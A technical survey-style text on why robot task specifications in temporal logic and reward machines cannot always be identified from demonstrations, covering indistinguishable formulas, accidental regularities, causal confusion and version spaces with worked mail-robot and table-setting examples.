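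The researchers also collected their data to cover many states and actions, so a missing action is better evidence that the action is impossible. An expert demonstrating a delivery is not trying to do this, and leaves out most of what the robot could safely do.

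## Specifications that the environment makes indistinguishable

Some formulas would remain impossible to tell apart even if an expert tried everything the robot could safely do. Two formulas are indistinguishable in an environment if every trace the environment can produce satisfies both or neither. Labels do not help, because any label that fits one formula also fits the other. More demonstrations can show that a pattern such as the two-step delay between pick-up and delivery was a coincidence, but only a different environment can separate indistinguishable formulas.

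### One corridor, then a second door

Suppose a corridor has a start, a mail room and a desk, in that order. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring place. A rack loads the mail automatically, so m is true whenever the robot is in the mail room. The proposition d is true whenever the robot is at the desk.

The robot can produce only 12 of the 4096 four-step traces. Four of the 12 reach the desk, and all four pass through the mail room first. The formulas F d and F(m ∧ F d) therefore both accept these four traces and reject the other eight. Even with all 12 reachable traces labelled, 2⁴⁰⁸⁴ sets of four-step traces would still fit the labels, because each of the other 4084 traces could be in the set or not.

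The ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in this corridor, since any plan that satisfies F d also satisfies F(m ∧ F d). If a second door opens between the start and the desk, there are 27 reachable four-step traces. F d accepts 19 of them, and F(m ∧ F d) accepts 7. A robot that pursues F d can then reach the desk in one move without any mail.

### Same verdicts, same behaviour, same demonstrations

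Formulas can also disagree on some reachable traces and still lead to the same behaviour, or at least the same demonstrations. The following examples add rooms to the original corridor and assume that the robot takes as few steps as possible.

| What the formulas share | Formulas | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on every reachable trace | F d; F(m ∧ F d) | The only way to the desk leads through the mail room. |
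| The optimal behaviour | F(m ∧ F d); G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) | The hazard zone is a dead-end side room, so an efficient robot never enters it. |
| The distribution of demonstrations | F(m ∧ F d); G ¬c ∧ F(m ∧ F d), where c means "on the carpet" | Two equally short passages lead to the desk, and the expert always avoids the carpeted one out of habit. |

Each row groups together more formulas than the one above it. If two formulas agree on every reachable trace, the same runs are optimal under both. If the same runs are optimal, an expert who always chooses among them in the same way produces the same demonstrations. Neither implication holds in reverse. A detour into the side room violates the hazard ban but not F(m ∧ F d), yet an efficient robot behaves identically under both formulas. The carpet rule removes an optimal route, but the demonstrations stay the same because this expert never took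 that route.

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can determine only how often the expert produces each trace. It therefore cannot distinguish between formulas that would lead this expert to produce the same distribution of traces.

The ordering follows work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function from each possible reward to the data it would generate. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two rewards that give the same data under f also give the same data under g. The paper uses the same comparison to decide whether ambiguity matters. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application.

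For the mail robot, a planner that works in the same building only needs a formula whose optimal behaviour is correct. A monitor that checks other robots needs a formula that gives the right verdict on every reachable trace, because those robots may enter the side room. Even a formula that gives the right verdict on every trace from the original building may be wrong in a different building.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers Boltzmann-rational experts, who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Their choices show which actions are best and how much worse the others are. A Boltzmann-rational robot would enter the side room less often if the task included the hazard ban, and a learner could notice this with enough demonstrations. The order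 in the table therefore assumes an expert who never errs.

### Specifications with the same implementations

When the agent doesn't control everything that happens, two specifications can disagree on reachable traces and still allow exactly the same reliable agents. Greimel, Bloem and colleagues studied this in *Open Implication* (2008) for systems that read inputs and produce outputs. Specification φ open-implies specification ψ if every system that satisfies φ for all inputs also satisfies ψ for all inputs. Two specifications are open equivalent if each open-implies the other.

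Their example comes from a project at the chip maker STMicroelectronics. An arbiter receives requests and sends acknowledgements, and its specification includes two requirements:

- R1: from some point on, the total numbers of requests and acknowledgements are equal.
- R2: acknowledgements never outnumber requests.

A trace with an acknowledgement followed by a single request satisfies R1 and violates R2. But the arbiter cannot predict whether a request will come, and if it acknowledges early and none follows, it violates R1. It can guarantee R1 only by waiting for each request, which also satisfies R2. R1 therefore open-implies R2, and R1 is open equivalent to R1 ∧ R2.

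Greimel and colleagues prove that this is the only way open implication can differ from ordinary implication. If φ open-implies ψ, then every trace that satisfies φ but violates ψ is "clairvoyant", meaning that at some point the system produces an output after which it can no longer guarantee φ against every possible future input. Such a trace satisfies φ only because the later inputs happen to be favorable.

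A demonstrator that guarantees success never produces a clairvoyant trace, so its demonstrations cannot distinguish open-equivalent specifications. If a careless arbiter acknowledged early and then happened to receive a request, that run would distinguish R1 from R1 ∧ R2, but only if someone labelled it. The equivalence also depends on unpredictable inputs. An arbiter that knew a request would arrive at noon could acknowledge it at 11:59, which satisfies R1 but not R2.

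If a learner only needs a specification for building reliable systems, it can choose whichever open-equivalent version is most convenient. For example, Greimel and colleagues used a program to prove that a rewritten specification for an industrial bus arbiter open-implies the original, so any arbiter built from the new version also satisfies the old one. The tool that generates the circuit ran out of memory on the original when more than 7 devices could control the bus, but it could handle 15 with the rewritten version. However, deciding open equivalence for LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

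### What an expert's policy reveals about a reward machine

Researchers have worked out the limits of identification most fully for reward machines, which are finite automata that read the propositions true at each step and emit a numerical reward. A reward machine can represent a task with several stages because, for example, a robot's reward for reaching a desk can depend on whether it has already been to the mail room.

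A learner that can act and observe the rewards can learn the right verdict for every reachable trace. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) start with a guessed reward machine and let an agent act on it. When a reward contradicts the guess, their program infers the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting traces found so far. They prove that, with long enough episodes, the learner almost surely finds a machine that agrees with the true one on every attainable sequence of propositions. For an environment with 16 states and a machine with 4, the episode length that guarantees this is 655,359 steps.

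In practice, much shorter episodes can be enough. Xu and colleagues used 100-step episodes for a simulated car that had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. The learned machine differed from the true one, but the two agreed on every sequence the road map allowed.

A learner that only watches an expert has less information. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that the learner sees the states and their propositions but not the rewards or the machine's current node (the paper's word for a state of the machine). The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so its best policy gives each action a definite probability. The learner receives these probabilities for each state after every possible history of propositions, up to some length.

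Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if an expert would act the same way under both after every history that can occur. A learner that only watches the expert cannot tell policy-equivalent machines apart, so it can at best recover the true machine up to this equivalence. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a related result for machines whose rewards vary at random. Replacing a machine that always gives a reward of 1 with one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

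Shehab and colleagues use differences in the expert's behaviour to find the machine's nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. For example, a robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order will leave room B for C if it hasn't visited C yet, but head for D if it has. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different nodes. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

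Histories of up to |S| × u² steps are enough for the learner, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. If the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, there are at most |S| × u² combinations of an environment state and a node from each machine, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves both machines ending in the same nodes. So if the learned machine wrongly merged two long histories, it would also merge two short ones, and the solver would already have rejected it.

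The bound can be far higher than necessary. For the patrol task on a 4 × 4 grid, it is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of 6 steps were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their nodes. With a hallway between the rooms, the robot took longer to reach the later stages of the task, so the learner needed longer histories. That test used 9 steps.

Policy equivalence can fail to distinguish success from failure, as a test with blocks shows. The robot had to stack the blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. Success brought a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d brought 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, nothing the robot did later could change its reward, so the expert followed the same random policy after a success as after a failure.

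More than 1000 machines with four nodes, the number in the true machine, fitted this behaviour. With three nodes, the solver found only one, apart from renaming. That machine presumably uses one node for both success and failure, since the expert's behaviour requires separate nodes for the two earlier stages. The rewards for entering that node can still make d worth avoiding, so a robot that followed the machine would behave correctly, but a person could not tell from the nodes alone which runs had failed.

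These results assume exact probabilities. A learner with only a finite set of demonstrations must estimate the probabilities, and some pairs of histories will look different by chance. In that case, Shehab and colleagues use a solver that can ignore some constraints for a penalty.

### When the labels are unknown too

The learner may not be told which places belong to room A, or even that there are four rooms. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) therefore have the learner infer the labels and the reward machine together from the state sequence and the expert's policy. They prove that histories of |S| × u² steps are still enough.

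With 9-step histories, the learner recovered the rooms and the machine on the patrol task, up to renaming. The 36 solutions came from six ways of naming the nodes and six ways of naming the labels. The choice of names makes no difference in the same building. In a new building, somebody would have to point out the mail room before the robot could use the machine, because the learner groups certain cells into one region but cannot identify that region as a mail room.

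The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. At 9 steps, the patrol task had about 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to keep apart, which took up almost 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues reduced this by letting the learner choose which histories to ask about:

1. The learner collects machines that fit the expert's policy after short histories.
2. It looks for two longer trajectories that about half of these machines send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes.
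3. It asks how the expert would act after each trajectory. If the answers differ, it discards every machine that sends both to the same node.

If the answers agree, the learner cannot discard anything, because two different nodes can have the same policy.

The patrol search began with 1152 candidates that fitted 6-step histories. When the learner used 200 of them to choose its questions, it reached the 36 correct solutions by 13 steps in 96.6% of 30 trials, while random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The active method took about half as long as the exhaustive one and needed 0.147 GB for the pairs. In a warehouse task with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, the active method used 100 candidates and succeeded in all 15 trials by 12 steps. Random questions had not produced a useful constraint by 20 steps.

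The method relies on an expert who can answer questions about any history, even a strange one. It keeps searching until the remaining machines are renamings of one another. That may never happen in a task like the blocks task, where different machines are policy-equivalent and no question can separate them. The researchers acknowledge that this stopping rule may be too strict and suggest testing for policy equivalence instead.

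### Demonstrations in several environments

For any two formulas that are not equivalent, some environment can in principle separate them. At least one trace satisfies only one of the formulas, and a designer can build a one-way corridor in which each place makes true exactly the propositions that hold at the matching step of that trace. The robot can then produce the trace, and a person can say whether it is acceptable.

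Successful demonstrations are less informative than such verdicts. In the building with two doors, a run that satisfies F(m ∧ F d) also satisfies F d, so the learner can reject F d only by assuming, as before, that the expert saves steps. If the person wants F d instead, the robot goes straight to the desk, and this run rules out F(m ∧ F d) without that assumption.

When the expert is efficient, the building determines how much one demonstration can reveal. The following table gives the number of moves in the shortest run for each of three candidates.

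| Building | F d | F m ∧ F d | F(m ∧ F d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start – mail room – desk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the same, with a door from the start to the desk | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| start – desk – mail room | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the last building, the length of a single demonstration is enough to identify the right candidate. The second floor plan in Chou and colleagues' coffee example helped for the same reason, since it made the correct order of visits require a longer route.

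A second environment can remove much of the ambiguity in an inferred reward function. With one expert in one environment, the reward has as many free parameters as there are states. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show that adding a second expert with the same reward but a different environment can reduce these to a single constant, which has no effect on behaviour. Whether it does depends on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and the two experts' discount factors (how much each values later rewards).

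Two experts may reveal enough for a learner to plan optimally in a third environment, even when the reward remains ambiguous. Similarly, a learner does not have to distinguish between two temporal formulas that agree in every building where the robot will work.

### When no available environment helps

Some propositions have the same truth value as each other in every environment anyone is likely to provide. Suppose p means that a parcel is on the robot and w means that its weight sensor registers a load. As long as the sensor works and the robot carries only parcels, F p and F w agree on every reachable trace. A demonstration could distinguish them only if the sensor were broken or the robot carried something else, such as bricks. Trained agents can likewise diverge when a correlation that always held in training fails in a new environment.

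Other separating environments are too dangerous to use, such as one in which the robot starts inside the hazard zone. A simulation can avoid the danger, but the reliability of the evidence then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes a variable that depends only on its own previous value, such as the weather in a simple model, then no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, a bonus for sunny days would not change what any expert does, because the agent cannot influence the weather.

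A temporal formula can also include such a requirement. If s means that the sun is shining, then in runs of fixed length, delivering is the best the robot can do under either F d or F d ∧ F s, whatever the building looks like. The person's verdict is more useful here than the robot's behaviour, because a single sunless run that the person accepts as a success rules out F d ∧ F s.

### When the learner has the environment wrong

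If the learner does not know the environment, the demonstrations may fit several combinations of formula and environment. Suppose an efficient expert always goes through the mail room, and the learner does not know whether the direct door to the desk is locked. The task could be to reach the desk, F d, with the door locked, or to visit the mail room and then the desk, F(m ∧ F d), with the door open. The learner can settle this by trying the door, but not by watching more demonstrations in the same building.

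Wrong probabilities in the learner's model of the environment also distort the evidence. The divergence score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, for example, uses that model to calculate how often random actions would satisfy a specification. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky corridor, where the robot slips with probability 1/32, each safe demonstration is worth about 0.023 bits in favour of G ¬h. If the learner's model sets the slip probability to 1/2 instead, random choices avoid the hazard in only three-quarters of the modelled runs, and the same demonstration is worth 0.415 bits. With the earlier penalty of 4 bits per subformula, G ¬h would then overtake "true" after 20 safe demonstrations instead of 353.

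Small errors in the learner's model of the environment can have large effects when runs never end. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) points out that a policy that is optimal in a nearly correct model is nearly optimal in reality for ordinary reward functions, but not necessarily for LTL. Suppose an action never leads into the hazard zone in the learner's model, but in reality does so once in a million steps on average. A robot that repeats the action forever satisfies G ¬h with certainty in the model and violates it with certainty in reality. Over a run of 1000 steps, the same error reduces the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points.

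An error in the model can also hide the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues warn that their rank test is very sensitive to small errors in estimated transition probabilities, and they give a separate condition for that case. With temporal formulas, a learner that gives a locked door a 0.1% chance of opening will count impossible traces as reachable. It may then treat two formulas as distinguishable when no possible demonstration could separate them.

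Shehab and colleagues' method for known labels avoids part of this problem. The SAT solver's constraints depend on the expert's action probabilities and on the propositions, but not on how likely each action is to succeed. The learner needs the transition probabilities only afterwards, to calculate the rewards, so a poor model of the dynamics could give it the wrong rewards without affecting the nodes or the transitions between them.

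Wrong labels are more damaging, but a learner that observes rewards may be able to detect them. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which the learner mislabels part of the environment and no reward machine fits the rewards it observes. No reward machine can fit, for instance, if two runs have the same sequence of labels but earn different rewards. A learner that sees only successful demonstrations can't detect wrong labels this way, because the specification "true" fits the demonstrations however the learner labels the environment.

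## Accidental regularities in the demonstrations

A pattern can appear in every demonstration even though neither the task nor the environment requires it. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the example of a teacher who always sets out the dishes before the cutlery when laying a dinner table. This could be a coincidence or a social convention. One accepted demonstration with the cutlery first would refute the rule that dishes must come first, so whether the learner can reject that rule depends on how likely it is to see such a demonstration.

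### Orders that arise by chance

The full table has eight pieces: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Suppose first that any order is acceptable. There are 8 × 7 = 56 rules of the form "x before y", such as (¬knife) U fork. For any two pieces, a demonstration satisfies one of the two rules about their order and refutes the other, so 28 rules fit the first demonstration. If the teacher chooses a new random order each time, every further demonstration refutes half of the remaining rules on average, so the expected number left after k demonstrations is 56/2ᵏ, which is 7 after three and about 0.9 after six.

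In the actual task, the dishes form a stack, so the dinner plate must come before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. Shah and colleagues calculate that this leaves 6720 valid orders. The stacking requirement also means that some accidental rules take more demonstrations to rule out, on average. Because the dinner plate has to precede two other pieces, it comes before the fork in three-quarters of the valid orders, so a random demonstration fits the rule "dinner plate before fork" with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

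A teacher's habit has a much larger effect. Suppose any order is acceptable again, but four pieces belong on the left and four on the right, and the teacher always finishes the left side before starting the right. Then 4 × 4 = 16 accidental rules, each saying that a particular left piece comes before a particular right piece, hold in every demonstration. More demonstrations can refute only rules about two pieces on the same side.

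The following table gives the expected number of accidental rules that still fit after 1, 3, 6 and 10 demonstrations.

| How the teacher chooses the order | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 28 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| at random, but with the dishes in the required order | 25 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| left side first, otherwise at random | 28 | 19 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

"All the dishes before all the cutlery" combines nine rules about pairs, and only one random order in 20 satisfies it. Three random demonstrations would all satisfy it once in 8000 tries. Even if the learner considered all 560 rules that put three pieces before three others, an average of only 0.07 rules would hold in all three random demonstrations. The learner can therefore rule out chance fairly quickly, but not the possibility that the teacher always works this way and would still accept another order.

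### Habits in recorded demonstrations

Recordings of people contain such habits. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* collected 71 demonstrations of the dinner-table task from six participants. With one prior, the most probable formula required the fork to come before the spoon, which was not part of the task. Only four demonstrations broke this rule. Some of the other 67 may have satisfied it vacuously, because not every meal called for all eight pieces. Under the chosen penalty, one violation would cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations, but here there were nearly 17 satisfying demonstrations for each violation.

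*Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations* (Dreher and Asfour, 2024) uses 60 recordings of six people making muesli. The only necessary order is to cut the banana before adding it to the bowl, which leaves 12 ways to arrange the four subtasks. The recordings contain only eight sequences, some far more common than others. Dreher and Asfour treat an order as necessary if it has held in every demonstration so far, and may relax it if a later one contradicts it. They would rather keep some unnecessary constraints than miss a real one. This seems sensible when a missing constraint could ruin the task and an extra one only makes the robot less flexible.

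A statistical test for a preferred order does not solve the problem, because habits also produce preferred orders. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) starts by assuming that either of two steps is equally likely to come first, then calculates the probability that a particular one tends to come first. After seven demonstrations in which that step came first, this probability is 255/256, whether the order is a requirement or a habit.

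They therefore also use evidence about the objects. If two steps have no relevant object in common, their method multiplies the probability by 0.05. It reduces the probability less if the first step places an object that helps predict where the second object goes, as a plate does for silverware. They tested this on longer tasks, with seven demonstrations chosen to favour similar orders. On a scale where 1 means the learned constraints match the true ones exactly, their method scored 0.92, while a rule that keeps every order until a counterexample appears scored 0.82. When the demonstrations varied more, the counterexample rule did better once there were more than three. Evidence about positions could also mislead a learner at the dinner table, where the fork ends up at the same distance from the plate whichever is placed first.

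### Propositions that are always true together

The learner may also be unable to tell which of two propositions matters. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will still grasp the cup correctly in every training example.

For the mail robot, suppose a lamp (l) happens to be on exactly when the robot picks up mail (m) in both demonstrations. F(m ∧ F d) fits, but so do the versions that replace m with l, m ∧ l or m ∨ l. Unlike the parcel and its weight sensor, the lamp and the mail are not connected by anything in the building, so the person could demonstrate a pick-up with the lamp off. This would refute the versions with l and m ∧ l, but not the more general version with m ∨ l.

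Coincidences become more common as the number of propositions grows. Suppose the mail robot's sensors report 100 irrelevant propositions, each true at random half the time. Each has a one-in-four chance of being true at both recorded pick-ups, and the same chance of being false at both. On average, 50 accidental rules of the form "whenever the robot picks up mail, this proposition is true" or "is false" will therefore fit the demonstrations. After ten demonstrations with one pick-up each, the average falls to about 0.2.

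A large vocabulary is therefore a minor problem if the coincidences are random. With 80 pieces, there are 6320 possible rules about order, but 13 random demonstrations bring the expected number of accidental rules below one, compared with six for eight pieces.

In practice, propositions seldom vary this conveniently. If someone records all the demonstrations in one building on one afternoon, many facts about the weather, lighting and furniture may stay the same throughout, and repeating the demonstrations that afternoon will not show whether those facts are part of the specification.

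### Why a preference for specific formulas makes this worse

A learner that prefers specific formulas includes as many of these coincidences as its hypothesis class allows. Of the four versions with the lamp, it chooses m ∧ l, so it counts a delivery as a failure if the mail was collected in the dark. After one demonstration at the dinner table, the most specific combination of ordering rules contains all 28 that fit the demonstration and allows only the teacher's exact order.

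Scoring formulas by how rarely random behaviour satisfies them has a similar effect. If random behaviour means laying the pieces in a random order, one order in six satisfies the real requirement for the stacked dishes, and one in 20 puts all the dishes before all the cutlery. Each demonstration therefore adds 2.6 bits to the requirement's score and 4.3 bits to the habit's.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah saw signs of this in simulation in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020). A learner given only demonstrations tended to become confident in formulas that did not match the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that several identical demonstrations may lead the learner to assign a high probability to a formula with too many constraints.

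### Causal confusion

Robots that learn to copy actions without inferring a formula make a related mistake. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a neural network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network fails to brake when it should. An identical network learns to drive well if the dashboard is covered.

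Testing the network on more demonstrations does not reveal the mistake, because the light and the brake go together in those too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. The network with the path predicted the demonstrator's actions better in new recordings, but it drove only about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions. Similarly, a temporal formula that includes a demonstrator's habit will pass a test on further demonstrations by the same person.

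Learning an accidental rule about order usually does less harm than learning a false cause. A robot that always lays the dishes first still sets the table correctly, but a car that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking may hit somebody.

Later research found the same problem in other forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with learners that repeat the previous action. Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a robot on two instructions, each always paired with its own camera position. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes familiar layouts overriding the instruction in models that take both images and language.

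### Limiting what the learner can express

Templates can rule out some accidental regularities in advance. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* allows three kinds of rule: a condition always holds, a subtask eventually happens, or one subtask comes before another. These templates can express an accidental order of subtasks but not an accidental two-step delay.

The result also depends on how the learner is allowed to combine ordering constraints. With sets of separate chains, the correct dinner-table formula was always among the five most probable. With branching trees, which favoured longer sequences, the learner added unnecessary constraints, such as placing the fork before the spoon. Separate chains suit this task because the only required order is a chain of three dishes, but a user would need to know something about the task to choose them.

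### Varying the starting conditions

Changing where the pieces are before each demonstration would help if the teacher tends to pick up the nearest piece first, but not if the teacher always lays the left side of the table first. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find observations that an imitating policy should ignore, without querying the expert further. Its tests cover two simple simulated control tasks.

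The conditions also have to vary independently of the task. Xing and colleagues consider a dataset made of two equal parts that share no tasks and no camera positions. Task and camera position vary independently within each part. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the association between task and camera position across the whole dataset is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, in bits: those of the tasks and of the camera positions in each part. If each part has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the association is 1. If each part has two equally common tasks and two equally common camera positions, C is 4 and the association is still 0.5. More variety within each part weakens the association, but recording the same tasks from the same camera positions in both parts can remove it altogether.

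### Interventions

A learner can also change a suspicious feature and observe the result. Switching the brake light on and off would show that the expert's braking does not depend on it. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act as if any of these sets were the true one. They then either run the network and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the states where its actions differ most from one set to another. On two control tasks, the first method found the correct causes after tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, but not on the Atari games they tried.

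A robot learning a temporal formula can perform a run and ask whether it was acceptable. The method in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* chooses the run whose acceptability is most uncertain. If the robot is unsure whether the plate must come before the bowl, it places only the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl would be uninformative, because that run satisfies both candidate formulas.

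In a user study, 27 people taught a robot to set a table with up to five pieces. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's runs. The robot then made no mistakes in its test runs, although the correct formula was the most probable for only 16 of the 27 participants. A robot can therefore perform well without identifying the exact formula, at least when the tests are at the same table.

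### Choosing the demonstrations

A teacher who knows what might mislead the learner needs few demonstrations. If the eight pieces have no required order, two demonstrations, one in any order and the other in reverse, refute all 56 possible ordering rules between pairs. Two are also enough when the dishes must form a stack. The teacher first lays the dishes in the required order and then the other five pieces. In the second demonstration, the teacher lays those five pieces in reverse and then the dishes in the required order. Only the three pairwise rules that the task requires remain, whereas ten random demonstrations would still leave 0.6 accidental rules on average.

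Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, found a similar but smaller advantage in a simulated task. They used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples and known facts, to learn rules for building towers from blocks, with stone at the bottom, then brick, then glass. The blocks' colours and shapes were irrelevant. The program needed an average of 243 sampled examples or 77 hand-picked ones to learn all the rules correctly.

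Both totals include negative examples. To make the sampled sets, the researchers kept every positive example and randomly dropped only negative ones, so the comparison does not show how many fewer examples a teacher would need by choosing only successes. They had also chosen the irrelevant details themselves, so they knew what might mislead the program.

Deliberate teaching may also leave some confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned rewards from people's preferences between trajectories. Demonstrations meant to teach reduced the number of examples needed, but every method of collecting preferences was still prone to causal confusion.

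If the demonstrations already exist, the learner can choose among them. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background. The method identified the demonstrations that caused failures and rebalanced the dataset, after which the robot succeeded in 84% of tests. Rebalancing works only if some demonstrations break the pattern. If every horizontal pull had a white background and no vertical pull did, the learner could not tell from any selection of demonstrations whether the background or the book on top determined the direction of the pull.

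## Keeping every consistent formula or committing to one

When several formulas fit the demonstrations, a learner can pick one, or keep them all and allow for their disagreements when it acts. Keeping several is usually better for a robot that has to act, as long as the learner limits the class of formulas or gives some more weight than others. Committing to one is better when a person has to read the result or a verifier has to check it.

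### Version spaces

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that keeps every candidate rule until an example conflicts with it. The remaining candidates form the version space. Mitchell used the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

A version space can be too large to list, but in a finite class its two boundaries describe it completely. The general boundary contains the maximally general formulas that fit the data, and the specific boundary contains the maximally specific ones. Every formula in the class that lies between the two boundaries also fits. As the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes, the most general hypothesis is "true" and the most specific is "false". Positive examples move the specific boundary up from "false", and negative examples move the general boundary down from "true".

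Successful demonstrations alone therefore leave the general boundary at "true", as the following table shows for the earlier class of seven mail-robot formulas. The last three columns count the four-step traces that all the remaining formulas accept, those that all of them reject, and those on which they disagree.

| Data | General boundary | Specific boundary | Accept | Reject | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
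| the two original demonstrations | true | the intended formula plus the two-step delay | 20 | 0 | 4076 |
| the same, plus a prompt delivery | true | G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) | 208 | 0 | 3888 |
| the same, plus the failure ({m}, {h}, {d}, {}) | G ¬h | G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) | 208 | 3840 | 48 |

A learner that classifies a trace only when every consistent formula agrees can certify some traces as acceptable after two demonstrations, but it can't certify any trace as a violation until it receives a negative example. This is inconvenient for a monitor, which has to report violations. A single labelled failure is enough for the learner to classify 3840 traces.

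In unrestricted LTLf, requiring unanimity is also useless for accepting new traces. The version space always contains the formula that accepts only the demonstrations, so every formula accepts the demonstrations and no other trace is accepted by all of them. A majority vote does not help either. Of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁴ sets of four-step traces that contain both original demonstrations, exactly half contain any given third trace, so the vote is tied on every other four-step trace, including both a prompt delivery and a walk through the hazard zone.

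### What a learner gains by keeping the set

A single formula does not show which of its parts are in doubt. After two demonstrations, a learner that follows the subset principle outputs a formula that requires the robot to deliver exactly two steps after a pick-up. The version space also contains formulas without this requirement.

The ambiguity may also be harmless. In the original building, the robot can choose one of the 20 traces that satisfy all seven formulas without determining whether the delay is a rule. The ambiguity matters only when no available run satisfies every candidate formula.

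A learner can also use the version space to choose which question to ask. After the prompt delivery, five formulas remain. An idle run satisfies "true" and G ¬h but violates the other three, so if the person rejects it, "true" and G ¬h are eliminated. If the person then rejects ({m}, {h}, {d}, {}), only the intended formula is left. Roy and Huang's learner similarly chooses its questions by looking for traces on which candidates disagree.

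### What a learner gains by committing

A person can read G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) and notice that the charger is missing, but few people could do this with 25 formulas and a probability for each.

Planning with one formula is also easier. For their dinner-table robot, Shah and colleagues built an automaton that tracks progress on every candidate formula at once. The automaton had 193 states with one formula and 3,025 with 25. The table has 256 possible states, so the planning problem grew from about 49,000 combined states to 774,400. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

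A learner that acts only when all consistent formulas agree may never be able to act. G(h → F d) and G(h → G ¬d) both fit the original demonstrations, but if a spill spreads to where the mail robot is standing, the first requires a delivery and the second forbids one. Standing still violates the first, so the robot cannot avoid the conflict by doing nothing.

The learner also cannot wait until only one formula remains. Yang and colleagues give an example with one hypothesis that rejects every item and, for each item, another that accepts only that item. If the right hypothesis is the one that rejects everything, a learner that tries it first is correct from the start. But however many labels the learner sees, every hypothesis that accepts only an unlabelled item still fits. Yang and colleagues prove that a version space shrinks to one hypothesis exactly when that hypothesis has a finite teaching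 set, regardless of the order of the labels. No formula in full LTLf has a finite teaching set, so the version space for full LTLf never shrinks to one formula, even with negative examples.

### A probability for each formula

A version space weights all its formulas equally and drops a formula after a single conflict with a demonstration. *Generalizing Version Spaces* describes this requirement of strict consistency as a fundamental limitation. A Bayesian learner relaxes both rules by giving each formula a probability that rises or falls with the evidence.

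In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, each candidate formula is a conjunction of clauses, such as "never touch the centrepiece" or "place the fork". Before any demonstrations, each possible clause about what must always hold has a 0.8 probability of being part of the task. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula then doubles that formula's weight once for every clause in the formula. If a mail robot used this method, the odds that the task includes the hazard ban would start at 4 to 1, then rise to 16 to 1 after two safe demonstrations and 4096 to 1 after ten.

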